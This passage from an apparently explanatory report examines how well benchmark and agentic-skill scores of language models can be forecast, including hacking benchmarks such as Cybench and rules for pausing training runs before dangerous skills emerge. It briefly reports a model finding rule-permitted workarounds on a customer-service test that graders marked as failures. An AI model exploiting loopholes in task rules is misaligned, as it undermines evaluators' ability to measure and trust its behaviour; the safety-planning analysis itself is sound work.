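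Treating checkpoints from one run as independent models makes a fit look better supported than it is. If the errors of checkpoints within a run had a correlation of 0.5, the OLMo 2 ladder's 1,400 checkpoints, about 88 from each run, would be equivalent to only about 32 independent models under the formula for related questions. Splitting checkpoints at random between the fit and the test would be even worse, because nearly identical models would be in both.

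Benchmarks that are nearly solved also make forecasting look easy. If the best earlier model scores 94 percent, a forecaster who predicts no change can underestimate the next model's score by at most 6 points. Comparing forecasts with the naive baseline reveals this, as does the signal-to-noise ratio. For Social IQa, that ratio fell from 8.7 among models with the compute of a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to 2.0 among those with the compute of the 32-billion-parameter one.

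### Owen's backtest of BIG-Bench and MMLU

Owen's law, which Maia Polo and colleagues compared with Sloth, comes from an earlier backtest summarized in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). The backtest covers 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude in compute.

The developers of these models had divided their compute between parameters and tokens in different ways, so Owen first put the models on a common scale. Owen used a loss formula to get each model's expected loss from its parameter and token counts, then calculated how much compute an optimally proportioned model would need to reach that loss. Owen used this "scaled compute" in place of the model's actual compute.

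GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The refitted formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives it a loss of 2.01. A model with 40 billion parameters trained on 800 billion tokens would reach the same loss with 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, so GPT-3's scaled compute is about 60 percent of its actual compute. The adjustment corrects for a poor balance between model size and amount of data, but not for better training text or a better architecture.

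Owen fitted S-shaped curves to the weaker models and predicted the stronger ones. Predictions of overall scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU were off by an average of 6 percentage points over a tenfold increase in compute, and the error grew gradually over larger increases. Forecasts also required some existing progress, because weak models' scores gave little indication of a later steep rise.

MMLU has 14,042 questions, which gives a margin of less than 1 point, so the limited number of questions cannot explain an error of 6 points. Differences between recipes probably cause much of the error. Bhagia and colleagues, who kept the architecture and data the same, had an average error of about 4 points on single tasks over distances of 80 and 200.

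Individual tasks were harder to predict in Owen's data. More than half had an error below 10 percent, but some, particularly multiple-choice tasks, had much larger errors. The forecasts still clearly beat chance and a baseline that used each task's average score.

Owen also extrapolated beyond the existing models. The BIG-Bench curve reached 80 percent, taken as human level, at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP of scaled compute. The compute needed for 90 percent confidence of reaching that score was 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about eight times as much.

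### Why averages are easier to predict

Averages are easier to predict partly because errors on different tasks cancel. In the earlier example, typical errors of 4 points on each of Gadre and colleagues' 17 tasks would produce an error of about 1 point in the average if the errors were independent. They rarely are, because a better recipe raises many scores at once. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3 between tasks, the error in the average would be 2.3 points, and adding more tasks could not bring it below 2.2.

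Averaging also smooths out jumps. Suppose scores on ten tasks each jump from 0 to 100 percent, one at every threefold increase in compute. The average rises by 10 points at each step, so a forecaster can extend the trend without knowing which task will jump next. A forecast for a single task could be wrong by 100 points.

An average can still be hard to forecast if the benchmarks in it are noisy or share an error. In *Signal and Noise*, the forecast for an average of six mathematics benchmarks was off by 46 percent with the usual scores, more than for GSM8K or MATH alone. Some single tasks, such as TriviaQA, had less noise than the averages and were easier to predict.

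### What a registered forecast adds

A forecaster can rerun a backtest until it gives a good result and publish only that version. Registering the method, the tasks and the interval in advance rules this out. It also tests whether the forecaster knew enough about the coming run, including its final recipe and any problems during training. A backtest can't test this because it uses models whose details are already known. Ruan and colleagues' registered formulas couldn't test it either, because they needed the new models' benchmark scores.

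One successful forecast is little evidence that a method's stated uncertainty is accurate. If its 90 percent intervals contain the result only 60 percent of the time, its first forecast will still probably succeed. Such a method would succeed six times in a row less than 5 percent of the time, but the six forecasts must be for separate training runs, because benchmark scores from one run tend to be all higher or all lower than forecast. The forecaster also has to publish failures, since otherwise they could build a record of successes by registering many forecasts and reporting only the ones that succeeded.

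Large training runs are too rare to provide many tests of forecasts registered before training. Backtests on past models are therefore the practical way to compare methods and estimate how error grows as forecasts extrapolate further. Researchers can then register forecasts to check whether the chosen method does as well on a run whose results nobody has seen.

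## Forecasting agentic skills

Most of the forecasts graded so far concern questions that a model answers in one go. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser, and receives the result of each action before choosing the next. A program called the scaffold runs the model's commands and returns the results. Many of the skills that developers most want to foresee, such as breaking into computer systems or doing AI research, are agentic, and scores on them are especially hard to forecast.

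### Long chains of steps

If a task has n independent steps that must all succeed, and an agent succeeds at each with probability p, its success rate on the task is p^n, the same formula as for exact match on a long answer. Over 20 steps, a success rate of 95 percent per step gives 36 percent for the whole task, and 99 percent per step gives 82 percent.

Many agentic tasks are far longer than that. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 20 large software projects, such as writing a C compiler. The median attempt takes 2,347 steps, compared with 187 for SWE-bench, where agents fix reported problems in existing software.

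| Success per step | 20 steps | 187 steps | 2,347 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.007% | Almost 0 |
| 99% | 82% | 15% | Almost 0 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 83% | 10% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 98% | 79% |

The formula underestimates how often real agents succeed, because they can notice and correct mistakes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, reviewed a sample of failed attempts by two OpenAI models. In 12 of 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had not worked, while the later reasoning model o1 did so in only 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. A forecaster therefore has to predict how well a model will recover from errors and how long it will persist, which a test of single steps does not measure.

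### What small runs leave out

A ladder of pretrained models is of little direct use for forecasting agentic skills, because models without post-training almost always fail agentic tasks. During post-training, developers teach models to use tools, increasingly with reinforcement learning, but small proxy runs usually skip that stage. Even if the developer gave every proxy run the same post-training, the smallest models might still complete no tasks.

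The scaffold and the inference compute (the compute a model uses while working on a task) also affect the score. People can change both after training ends, so a forecast for a run depends on scaffold software that nobody has written yet.

Testing agents also takes a lot of compute. Attempts at SWE-Marathon tasks average 27.2 million tokens, so testing one system five times on each of the 20 tasks takes about 2.7 billion. The best system that Desai and colleagues tested solved fewer than 30 percent of the tasks. At a score of 30 percent, 100 independent attempts would give a standard error of 4.6 points. If repeated attempts at a task always gave the same result, the standard error would be about 10 points.

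Faults in a test can also hide or imitate progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its model Claude Opus 4.5 reports that on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, tight resource limits made up to 13 percent of results unreliable, mainly because the test environments ran out of memory. It also reports that on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service, Opus 4.5 found ways to help customers that the rules technically allowed but that were graded as failures. Opus 4.5 scored about 70 percent, the same as the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a forecaster using these scores would have seen no improvement. After Anthropic corrected the tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 87.8 percent and Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4 percent.

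### Predicting GPT-4 from weaker models

Ruan and colleagues made an early attempt to forecast agent scores with their observational scaling law. They predicted each model's overall score on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of varied agent tasks, from its results on seven ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. All the models had been post-trained, and some were proprietary models whose training compute is secret.

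The team held out the top 10 percent of models on each benchmark, which left only GPT-4 and Claude 2 to test on AgentBench and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. They report that all three predictions were accurate, even though the held-out models did much better than the models used to fit the formulas. HumanEval had a large weight in both formulas, which suggests that coding ability mattered a lot for these tasks.

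Three results from two models are weak evidence that the method would work on other agents. Like the team's other forecasts, these needed the new models' scores on ordinary benchmarks.

### Forecasting from the release date

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast the best agent score that any model would reach by a given date. They compared six methods, each based on either training compute or release date. Two methods predict the benchmark score directly with an S-shaped curve. The other four first predict a general measure of ability with a straight line, then convert it to a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve.

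One measure of ability was the first principal component of the models' benchmark scores. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. The Elo system turns these choices into ratings. A 100-point lead means users should prefer the higher-rated model about 64 percent of the time.

In the backtest, the team sorted 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. They counted only the errors for models that set a new best score. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

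| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The release date was probably a good predictor because it reflects improvements in training recipes as well as growth in compute. But the two most accurate methods do not take compute as an input, which is a drawback for a developer who is planning a run and knows how much compute it will use.

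The backtest gives limited support for forecasting agentic skills. Its six benchmarks tested knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and instruction following, and none was agentic. Few models set new best scores, and some of the test periods lasted only about two months.

For the agent forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo from release date and then score from Elo, because many leading models lacked the benchmark results needed to compute the principal component. They tested 17 models on SWE-bench Verified, the 500 SWE-bench problems that engineers have checked, and on Cybench, 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. Their simple scaffold gave the model two command shells and a file editor, and limited it to 50 messages and 2 million tokens.

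They also forecast performance with the best available elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, scaffold and inference compute that get the best performance from a model. For these forecasts they added results from public leaderboards. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62.2 percent with the best public one.

### Grading the forecasts for January 2026

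The forecasts date from February 2025, about eleven months before their target date. The table compares them with the best matching scores published around the target date.

| Benchmark and elicitation | Forecast | Published score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, simple scaffold | 54% | 76.8% | 22.8 too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, best elicitation | 87% | 80.9% | 6.1 too high |
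| Cybench, simple scaffold | 55% | 55% | 0, but see below |
| Cybench, best elicitation | 66% | 82% | 16 too low |

The 80.9 and 82 percent scores are Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) describes a run of the official leaderboard in which the same model scored 76.8 percent. That run used one small agent program and the same prompt for every model. SWE-bench's developers describe the setup as a minimal loop with a command shell and no other tools, so it is even simpler than the scaffold in the forecast.

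The leaderboard run used a high reasoning setting, which the simple-scaffold forecast did not account for. This probably explains little of the 22.8-point error, because in Anthropic's own tests Opus 4.5 scored 80.6 percent with extended reasoning and 80.9 percent without it. The gap between a simple scaffold and the best published result had meanwhile shrunk from 29 points to about 4, probably because developers had trained their models to work as agents without much help.

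The apparently perfect Cybench forecast of 55 percent deserves little credit, because the score it matched leaves out a stronger model. TakeOverBench's *Cyber-offense*, which copies its scores from Cybench's public leaderboard, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 first with 55 percent and has no entry for Opus 4.5. In Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 4.5 scored 60 percent and Opus 4.5 scored 82 percent, so Opus 4.5 would almost certainly have scored well above 55 percent on the leaderboard. Anthropic used a fairly plain setup, with a code editor, a terminal and standard security tools. If its 82 percent counts as a simple-scaffold result, the forecast was 27 points too low.

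Depending on how one grades that forecast, the typical error over all four was 14 or 20 points, compared with 9.5 in the backtest. Some increase was likely, because the forecasts looked further ahead and covered a different kind of task. A fifth forecast, for a set of AI research problems called RE-Bench, was also too low. On this benchmark, the starting code scores 0 and a human expert scores 1. The team predicted 0.73, and the best published result at the end of 2025 was 1.13, though it covered only five of the seven problems.

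Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they left out the new reasoning models, and later results support the warning. They expected a simple scaffold to reach 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified in January 2028, but Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows a model at 97 percent with the same minimal agent by 1 September 2026. They expected the best elicitation to reach 90 percent on Cybench in December 2026, with a 95 percent interval starting in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved all 35 tasks in a subset of the benchmark, according to *Cybench*, a web page that summarizes Anthropic's results.

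The forecasts still did better than assuming no progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the start of 2025 and the median predictions of 421 survey participants. The third column below shows the errors that would have resulted from using the starting scores as forecasts.

| Benchmark | Error of Pimpale and colleagues | Error with no change | Error of the survey median |
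|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 6.1 points | 9.2 points | 7.1 points |
| Cybench | 16 points | 47 points | 20 points |
| RE-Bench | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.03 |

The statistical method did slightly better than the survey of interested people on two benchmarks and much worse on the third, so it had no clear advantage in this small sample. Epoch AI notes that some people underestimated the Cybench score because they expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. A fitted curve doesn't take that possibility into account.

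### Measuring agents by the length of their tasks

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified soon become too easy, which makes long trends hard to follow. Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organization that tests AI agents, proposed a scale that covers both weak and strong models, called the 50 percent time horizon. A model's horizon is the length of task that it completes with a 50 percent success rate. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes.

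The team used 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people about a second and the longest take many hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, for a total of 2,529 hours. For each model, the team then fitted the probability of success as

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

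OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes for 50 percent success. Horizons for 80 percent success were four to six times shorter. If the factor is five, β is about 0.86, and o3 should complete 80 percent of 22-minute tasks and 20 percent of tasks that take about nine hours.

These figures show how far real agents depart from the simple chain of steps. If o3 had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human work, a horizon of 110 minutes would imply a success rate of only 3 percent on nine-hour tasks. One reason is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeds at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

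The longest horizon doubled every 207 days on average, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days, from GPT-2 in 2019, which had a horizon of 2 seconds, to o3 in 2025. The doubling time for 80 percent success was almost the same, at 204 days. Among models from 2024 alone, the doubling time was 143 days. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's result in the same direction.

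The level of the time horizon depends heavily on which people and tasks set the scale. On a small sample of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the idea to a different set of machine-learning tasks and uses a language model to estimate how long people would take. It gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours, compared with METR's estimate of about 12 hours.

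### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who later joined METR, used this trend to predict the longest time horizon at the end of the year. The leading model was then Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours. If the horizon doubled every 207 days after that model's release, it would reach about 19 hours by the end of 2026. With the faster doubling time of 143 days, it would reach 35 hours.

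Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. Within weeks, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at around 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked "much too conservative", and raised the guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours.

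A horizon of 12 hours is only half of Cotra's original median, but the forecast looked too low because ten months of progress remained. Even at the slower doubling time, a 12-hour horizon in February would grow to about 36 hours by the end of December, close to the top of Cotra's stated range.

However, the 95 percent interval for the estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Extending those limits at the same rate gives a range of 16 to about 200 hours at the end of the year, so the original forecast could be anywhere from slightly too high to far too low. The interval was wide mainly because the task set had only 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, which left few failures from which to estimate its limit.

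METR added a notice in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra's median forecast is above that limit, so METR needs harder tasks before anyone can check it properly. Cotra also doubts that the scale will remain meaningful for much longer tasks, because a project that takes a person months usually divides into shorter pieces that several agents could work on at once.

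The 80 percent horizon gives a clearer answer because it depends on shorter tasks, of which there are more. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasters expected this horizon to be 3 hours at the end of 2026, but that models reached 3 hours in April. Todd's own forecast was 6 hours. He says that many of his earlier forecasts were too low because he put them about halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. Cotra's median also lies between the two trends. A trend forecast can therefore be wrong even when the curve fits well, because the forecaster still has to choose how much past data to fit.

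### The size of elicitation error

Elicitation error is the difference between the score a model gets in a particular setup and the score it could get in the best setup. It can be as large as the error in the forecast.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is an extreme example of how much the test setup can affect a score. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, leading models scored under 1 percent, while people could solve every environment in it. Astra scored 70.3 percent in the standard setup and 100 percent in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). A forecast of 70 percent would have been almost exactly right for the standard setup but 30 points too low for the adapted one.

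The setup can also change the trend across model sizes. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* tested three sizes of GPT-5.4 on a harder set of software problems, first with a plain command-line scaffold and then with OpenAI's Codex program.

| Model | Plain scaffold | Codex | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 points |
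| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 points |

The score rises by 13 points from the smallest model to the largest with the plain scaffold, but by less than 3 with Codex. Extending these trends to a larger model would predict a clear gain with the plain scaffold and almost none with Codex. Adding a fixed number of points for better elicitation would not correct the forecast, because the smaller models gain much more from Codex than the largest does. A developer's own scaffold also does not always produce a higher score. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7 percent with the plain scaffold, above the 53.4 percent Anthropic reported.

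More inference compute also raises scores, through repeated attempts or teams of agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20 percent on Cybench's public leaderboard, but Anthropic reports 35.9 percent on a 37-task subset when the model had ten attempts at each task. On an internal search test, Opus 4.5 scored 74.8 percent alone and 87.0 percent when it directed several copies of a smaller model.

A forecast for an agent therefore has to specify the scaffold, the token budget, the number of attempts and the exact list of tasks. For example, Opus 4.5 scored 82 percent in Anthropic's original Cybench test, which left out at least one task, and 89 percent in the later one with 35 tasks. A Cybench forecast without a task list could be accurate for one test and inaccurate for the other. For safeguards, the forecast should also cover the best setup that someone is likely to build after release, since a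 person misusing the model does not have to use the standard one.

### Whether agentic skill is one quantity

Time horizons and Elo ratings both reduce a model's ability to one number. Such a number is most useful if agents' skills at different kinds of work improve together, and if one difficulty scale applies to all of that work.

OpenAI's internal figures are evidence against a single scale of difficulty for all types of task. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

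These differences can be compared in logits. The improvement from 23 to 46 percent is 1.05 logits in seven months, and the gap between 25 and 79 percent is 2.42 logits, or about 16 months of improvement at that rate. Unless the two kinds of work take humans very different amounts of time, that time alone is a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed. The figures also depend on which tasks researchers chose to give the agent, and researchers may have kept the hardest ones for themselves.

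A single underlying ability could still explain most of the progress, and some kinds of work may just be harder for models than others. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models' results on different tasks, so models that did well on one usually did well on the rest. Zhu analyzed twelve benchmarks, some of them agentic, and also found one strong general factor.

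The rate of improvement differs between tests, however. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, twice as fast as on their main tasks in the same period. They suggest that the human time estimates for the easier problems may be too low, which would exaggerate the growth. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the comparison to areas such as self-driving and computer use, with less robust data. METR found similar exponential trends there but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

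Skills can also diverge within one model's training. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.5 during development and found that some were better at biology and related subjects while others were better at hacking or autonomous work. A general measure is therefore a reasonable starting point for forecasting average performance across many agent tasks. Forecasting a particular skill also requires results on that skill, preferably from several generations of models, to check whether it improves at the same rate as the rest.

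### No published forecast for a planned run

None of these attempts predicted an agent's score from the plan for a specified training run.

| Forecast | Evidence it needs | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | The finished model's ordinary benchmark scores | That model's agent score |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Release dates, Elo ratings and agent scores of earlier models | The best score at a future date |
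| Cotra | Release dates and time horizons of earlier models | The longest horizon at a future date |

Cotra and Pimpale et al. only extended trends over time, so their forecasts would be the same whether a developer planned to use 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP for its next model. Ruan et al. predicted the scores of particular models, but only after those models existed. OpenAI's research figures and the ARC-AGI-3 results are measurements that came without forecasts.

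No developer seems to have published a forecast of agent scores based on its own proxy runs. The closest work is by Yu and colleagues, who ranked base models for SWE-bench Verified but did not predict their scores, and by Khatri and colleagues, who extrapolated reinforcement-learning curves, but not for agent tasks.

A developer could try to combine these parts by predicting the base model's performance from a ladder, giving several proxy models the planned post-training, and testing them all with a fixed scaffold. Each step would add error, and the proxy models would have to be large enough to complete some of the tasks. The developer could get a better forecast after pretraining the target model and starting its reinforcement learning, but by then it would already have paid for the pretraining.

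## How precise a forecast must be to start or continue a run

Before a training run, a developer may only need to know whether a dangerous skill could reach a level that requires safeguards the developer doesn't have yet. How precise the forecast must be depends on how close it is to that level and on how much worse it would be to wrongly go ahead than to wrongly stop.

### The decision rule

Suppose a score above T calls for safeguards that are not ready. Let p be the probability that the finished model passes T, H the harm if it does, and B the benefit of going ahead. The developer should go ahead only if

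pH < B,

which means that p must be below B/H. If the harm would be 100 times the benefit, the tolerable probability is 1 percent. If the developer could instead wait a few months for the safeguards, B is only the value of having the model sooner. Should that be a tenth of the model's full value, the tolerable probability drops to 0.1 percent. The rule also assumes that the developer counts harm to other people in full, which its own finances give it little reason to do.

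If forecast errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, 99 percent of results fall below the forecast plus 2.33 standard deviations. If the tolerable probability is 1 percent, T must therefore be at least 2.33 standard deviations above the forecast. The table gives this margin for an error of 2 points and for one of 8.2 points, the lowest typical error in the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues.

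| Tolerable probability | Standard deviations | Margin if the error is 2 points | Margin if the error is 8.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 2.6 | 10.5 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 3.3 | 13.5 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.7 | 19.1 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 6.2 | 25.3 |

If T is 60 percent and the tolerance is 1 percent, the more precise forecaster can approve a run with a forecast of up to 55 percent, while the less precise one can approve only up to 41 percent.

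Published errors often need adjusting before they are used in this rule. The 8.2 points are a root mean square error, which equals the standard deviation if the forecasts are neither too high nor too low on average. Many papers instead report the average absolute error, which must be multiplied by 1.25 to get the standard deviation if errors are normally distributed. An average absolute error of 2 points, like that of Apple's direct law, therefore needs a margin of 5.8 points instead of 4.7. If a method's forecasts are typically 5 points too low, as forecasts of agent scores have tended to be, the margin grows by 5 more points.

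### Why the real margin is wider

Assuming that forecast errors are normally distributed is optimistic, because forecasting methods tend to work well until a trend breaks and then fail badly. Suppose a method's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points in 95 percent of cases and 20 points in the other 5 percent. The margin for a 1 percent risk is then 16.8 points, compared with 4.7 if the standard deviation were always 2. Using a normal distribution with the standard deviation of all cases combined, 4.9 points, still gives too small a margin, 11.3 points.

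The forecaster also has to estimate the typical error from the few past forecasts available. With only four past errors, the factor rises from 2.33 to 3.75 even if the errors are normally distributed. An estimated typical error of 8.2 points then requires a margin of 31 points.

A steep curve widens the margin in a way that is easy to miss when the forecast is low. Suppose the score rises by 2 logits for each tenfold increase in compute, and the forecaster is unsure of the target run's effective compute by a factor of two (one standard deviation). The same uncertainty gives very different margins along the curve:

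| Forecast | Lowest safe T at 1% risk | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.6% | 5.6 |
| 10% | 31% | 21 |
| 50% | 80% | 30 |
| 90% | 97% | 7 |

At a forecast of 10 percent, the margin is 21 points. The curve is still fairly flat there, but a model that does better than forecast moves onto the steep part. A forecaster who used only the slope at 10 percent would calculate a margin of 12.6 points. Dangerous skills will often be on the flat part of the curve, with low scores so far and a steep rise possibly ahead.

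Finally, the score may not measure the danger. T is someone's judgement of where the danger begins, and that judgement has its own error. If this error has a standard deviation of 10 points and is independent of the forecast error, the margins for forecast errors of 8.2 and 2 points become 30 and 24 points. Making the forecast four times as precise then reduces the margin by only 6 points, and the developer would gain more from a better test. No margin is enough if the developer thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the model could do serious damage despite a low score, because that chance alone exceeds the tolerable 1 percent.

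### Stopping a safe run, and choosing between two recipes

A wide margin can also stop safe runs. Suppose a run has a forecast of 50 percent, a T of 60 and an error of 8.2 points. The chance of passing T is 11 percent, so the expected harm is 11 times the benefit and the developer should stop. But 89 percent of such runs would have been safe, and stopping them loses their whole benefit. With an error of 2 points, the developer could have gone ahead. The developer could therefore reasonably spend a large part of the run's expected benefit on a better forecast, for instance by training a bigger ladder.

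Most decisions in training are easier than deciding whether to start or continue a run. Patel (2026) describes building a language model as a long series of comparisons between data sets, architectures and post-training recipes. Any error that affects both forecasts in a comparison equally cancels. Suppose two recipes differ by 3 points and each forecast has an error of 8.2 points. If the errors were independent, the forecaster would pick the better recipe only 60 percent of the time. At a correlation of 0.95, which is plausible when both forecasts come from similar ladders, that would rise to 88 percent.

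A developer that picks the worse of two data recipes loses only the difference in performance between them, and it is most likely to pick wrongly when that difference is small. The 80 percent success rate in *DataDecide* is therefore useful for choosing data, but a method that was wrong one time in five about whether a model would cross a dangerous threshold would be of little use for planning safeguards.

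### Pausing to test

A developer does not have to settle everything before the run. It can stop at intermediate checkpoints, test the model and forecast again from there. Suppose that the standard deviation of the error is 3 points for every tenfold increase in compute beyond the last tested model. For a target run with 100 times the compute of the largest proxy run, the margins at 1 percent risk would be:

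| Last model tested | Distance to the end of the run | Error in points | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest proxy run | 100 times | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| Checkpoint at 10% of the run | 10 times | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Checkpoint at 25% | 4 times | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Checkpoint at 50% | 2 times | 0.9 | 2.1 |

If T were 60 and the forecast were 50, the developer could not commit to the whole run at the start. It could still train to the first checkpoint if the forecast for that checkpoint were, say, 35 percent. If the final forecast were still 50 after the test there, the 7-point margin would let the developer continue to the end.

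Noise in the test limits how much the forecast can improve. At a score of 50 percent, a standard error of 0.9 percentage points requires about 3,000 independent questions, far more than most tests of dangerous skills contain.

The test also has to measure what the model could do if training ended at that point. A checkpoint from the middle of a run usually scores lower than that, so the developer has to train a copy further while lowering the learning rate, and then post-train it. Bhagia and colleagues lowered the rate this way for their 7-billion-parameter model, which added only about 1.3 percent to the tokens in that run.

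How often a developer needs to pause a run depends on how far ahead it can forecast. For skills on which models still score at chance, fine-tuning predicted improvement across at most about a fourfold increase in compute. A run from 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP would then need four pauses before the end. It would need nine if forecasts reached only a twofold increase, which was about the limit on two of the four tasks.

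Pausing a run protects people only if the developer is willing to stop it, and the case for continuing gets stronger as the run goes on. Suppose a model is worth $150 million and costs $100 million to train. Before the run, going ahead gains $50 million. Halfway through, continuing gains $100 million, because half of the cost is already spent. A rule that weighs this gain against the expected harm then tolerates twice the probability of harm, although the harm is no smaller. A developer that doesn't want its standard to loosen has to set the tolerable probability before the run and keep to it.

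### Forecasting the rest of a run

Two recent projects tried to predict the rest of a training run from its first 20 percent, so the full run used five times the compute of the part they observed. NeuNeu, the neural network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, predicts a run's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and the probabilities that the current model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. The team kept these probabilities separate because two models with the same average loss can be good at predicting different tokens. They trained the network on 144 public runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters.

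NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 points, little more than half that of S-shaped laws, even though the team gave those laws the true future loss. However, the laws were at a disadvantage because they did not use the new run's early accuracies. On ten standard benchmarks, the average error was 3.6 points for the S-shaped laws, 1.8 for the full network, and 2.1 for a version of the network that used accuracies but no losses. Most of the gain therefore came from using the run's own accuracies, which any developer can measure.

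The error also varied widely, from 0.5 points on HellaSwag to 5.3 on BoolQ. If errors were normally distributed, keeping the risk to 1 percent would require margins of 1.5 and 15 points. NeuNeu estimates its own uncertainty, and its 80 percent intervals contained 77.6 percent of the results. But the highest value it predicts is the 90th percentile, so a developer cannot use it to check whether the chance of passing T is below 1 percent. It is better suited to comparing training configurations, which it ranked correctly 76.6 percent of the time, versus about 64 percent for the S-shaped laws.

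*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether general-purpose language models can forecast training runs. Its benchmark, Tea Leaves, has 682 public runs covering pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The forecaster is given the start of a run's loss or reward curve, along with the run's settings, a description and parts of the training code, and predicts the rest of the curve. Predicting a benchmark score would require a further step.

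A forecasting method's skill is how much it improves on repeating the last observed value, where 0 means no improvement and 1 means a perfect forecast. On the smooth losses of pretraining and fine-tuning, the best language model had a skill of 0.66, so its error was about a third of the error from repeating the last value. The best curve-fitting method, which used only the numbers, was almost as good at 0.62. On the noisy rewards of reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method 0.13. Skill also dropped on runs that hobbyists and other outside users had logged sparsely. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.31 on these runs, compared with 0.65 on loss curves.

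No method could reliably predict which runs would fail, so a developer can't treat a favorable forecast as evidence that nothing will go wrong. The weak results on reinforcement learning matter because that stage now produces much of the gain in capability.

On the same benchmark, adding related runs to the prompt cut the error in loss-curve forecasts by 39 percent, so a developer's own ladder remains useful after the target run has started. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained pairs of models whose code differed only in a change that took effect after the first 20 percent of training. Given a description of the change, the two strongest language models correctly predicted the better run in all 36 pairs. Choosing whichever run was ahead at that point would have been right 46 percent of the time. As with NeuNeu, choosing between runs was much easier than predicting trouble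 in a single run.

### Limits based on loss

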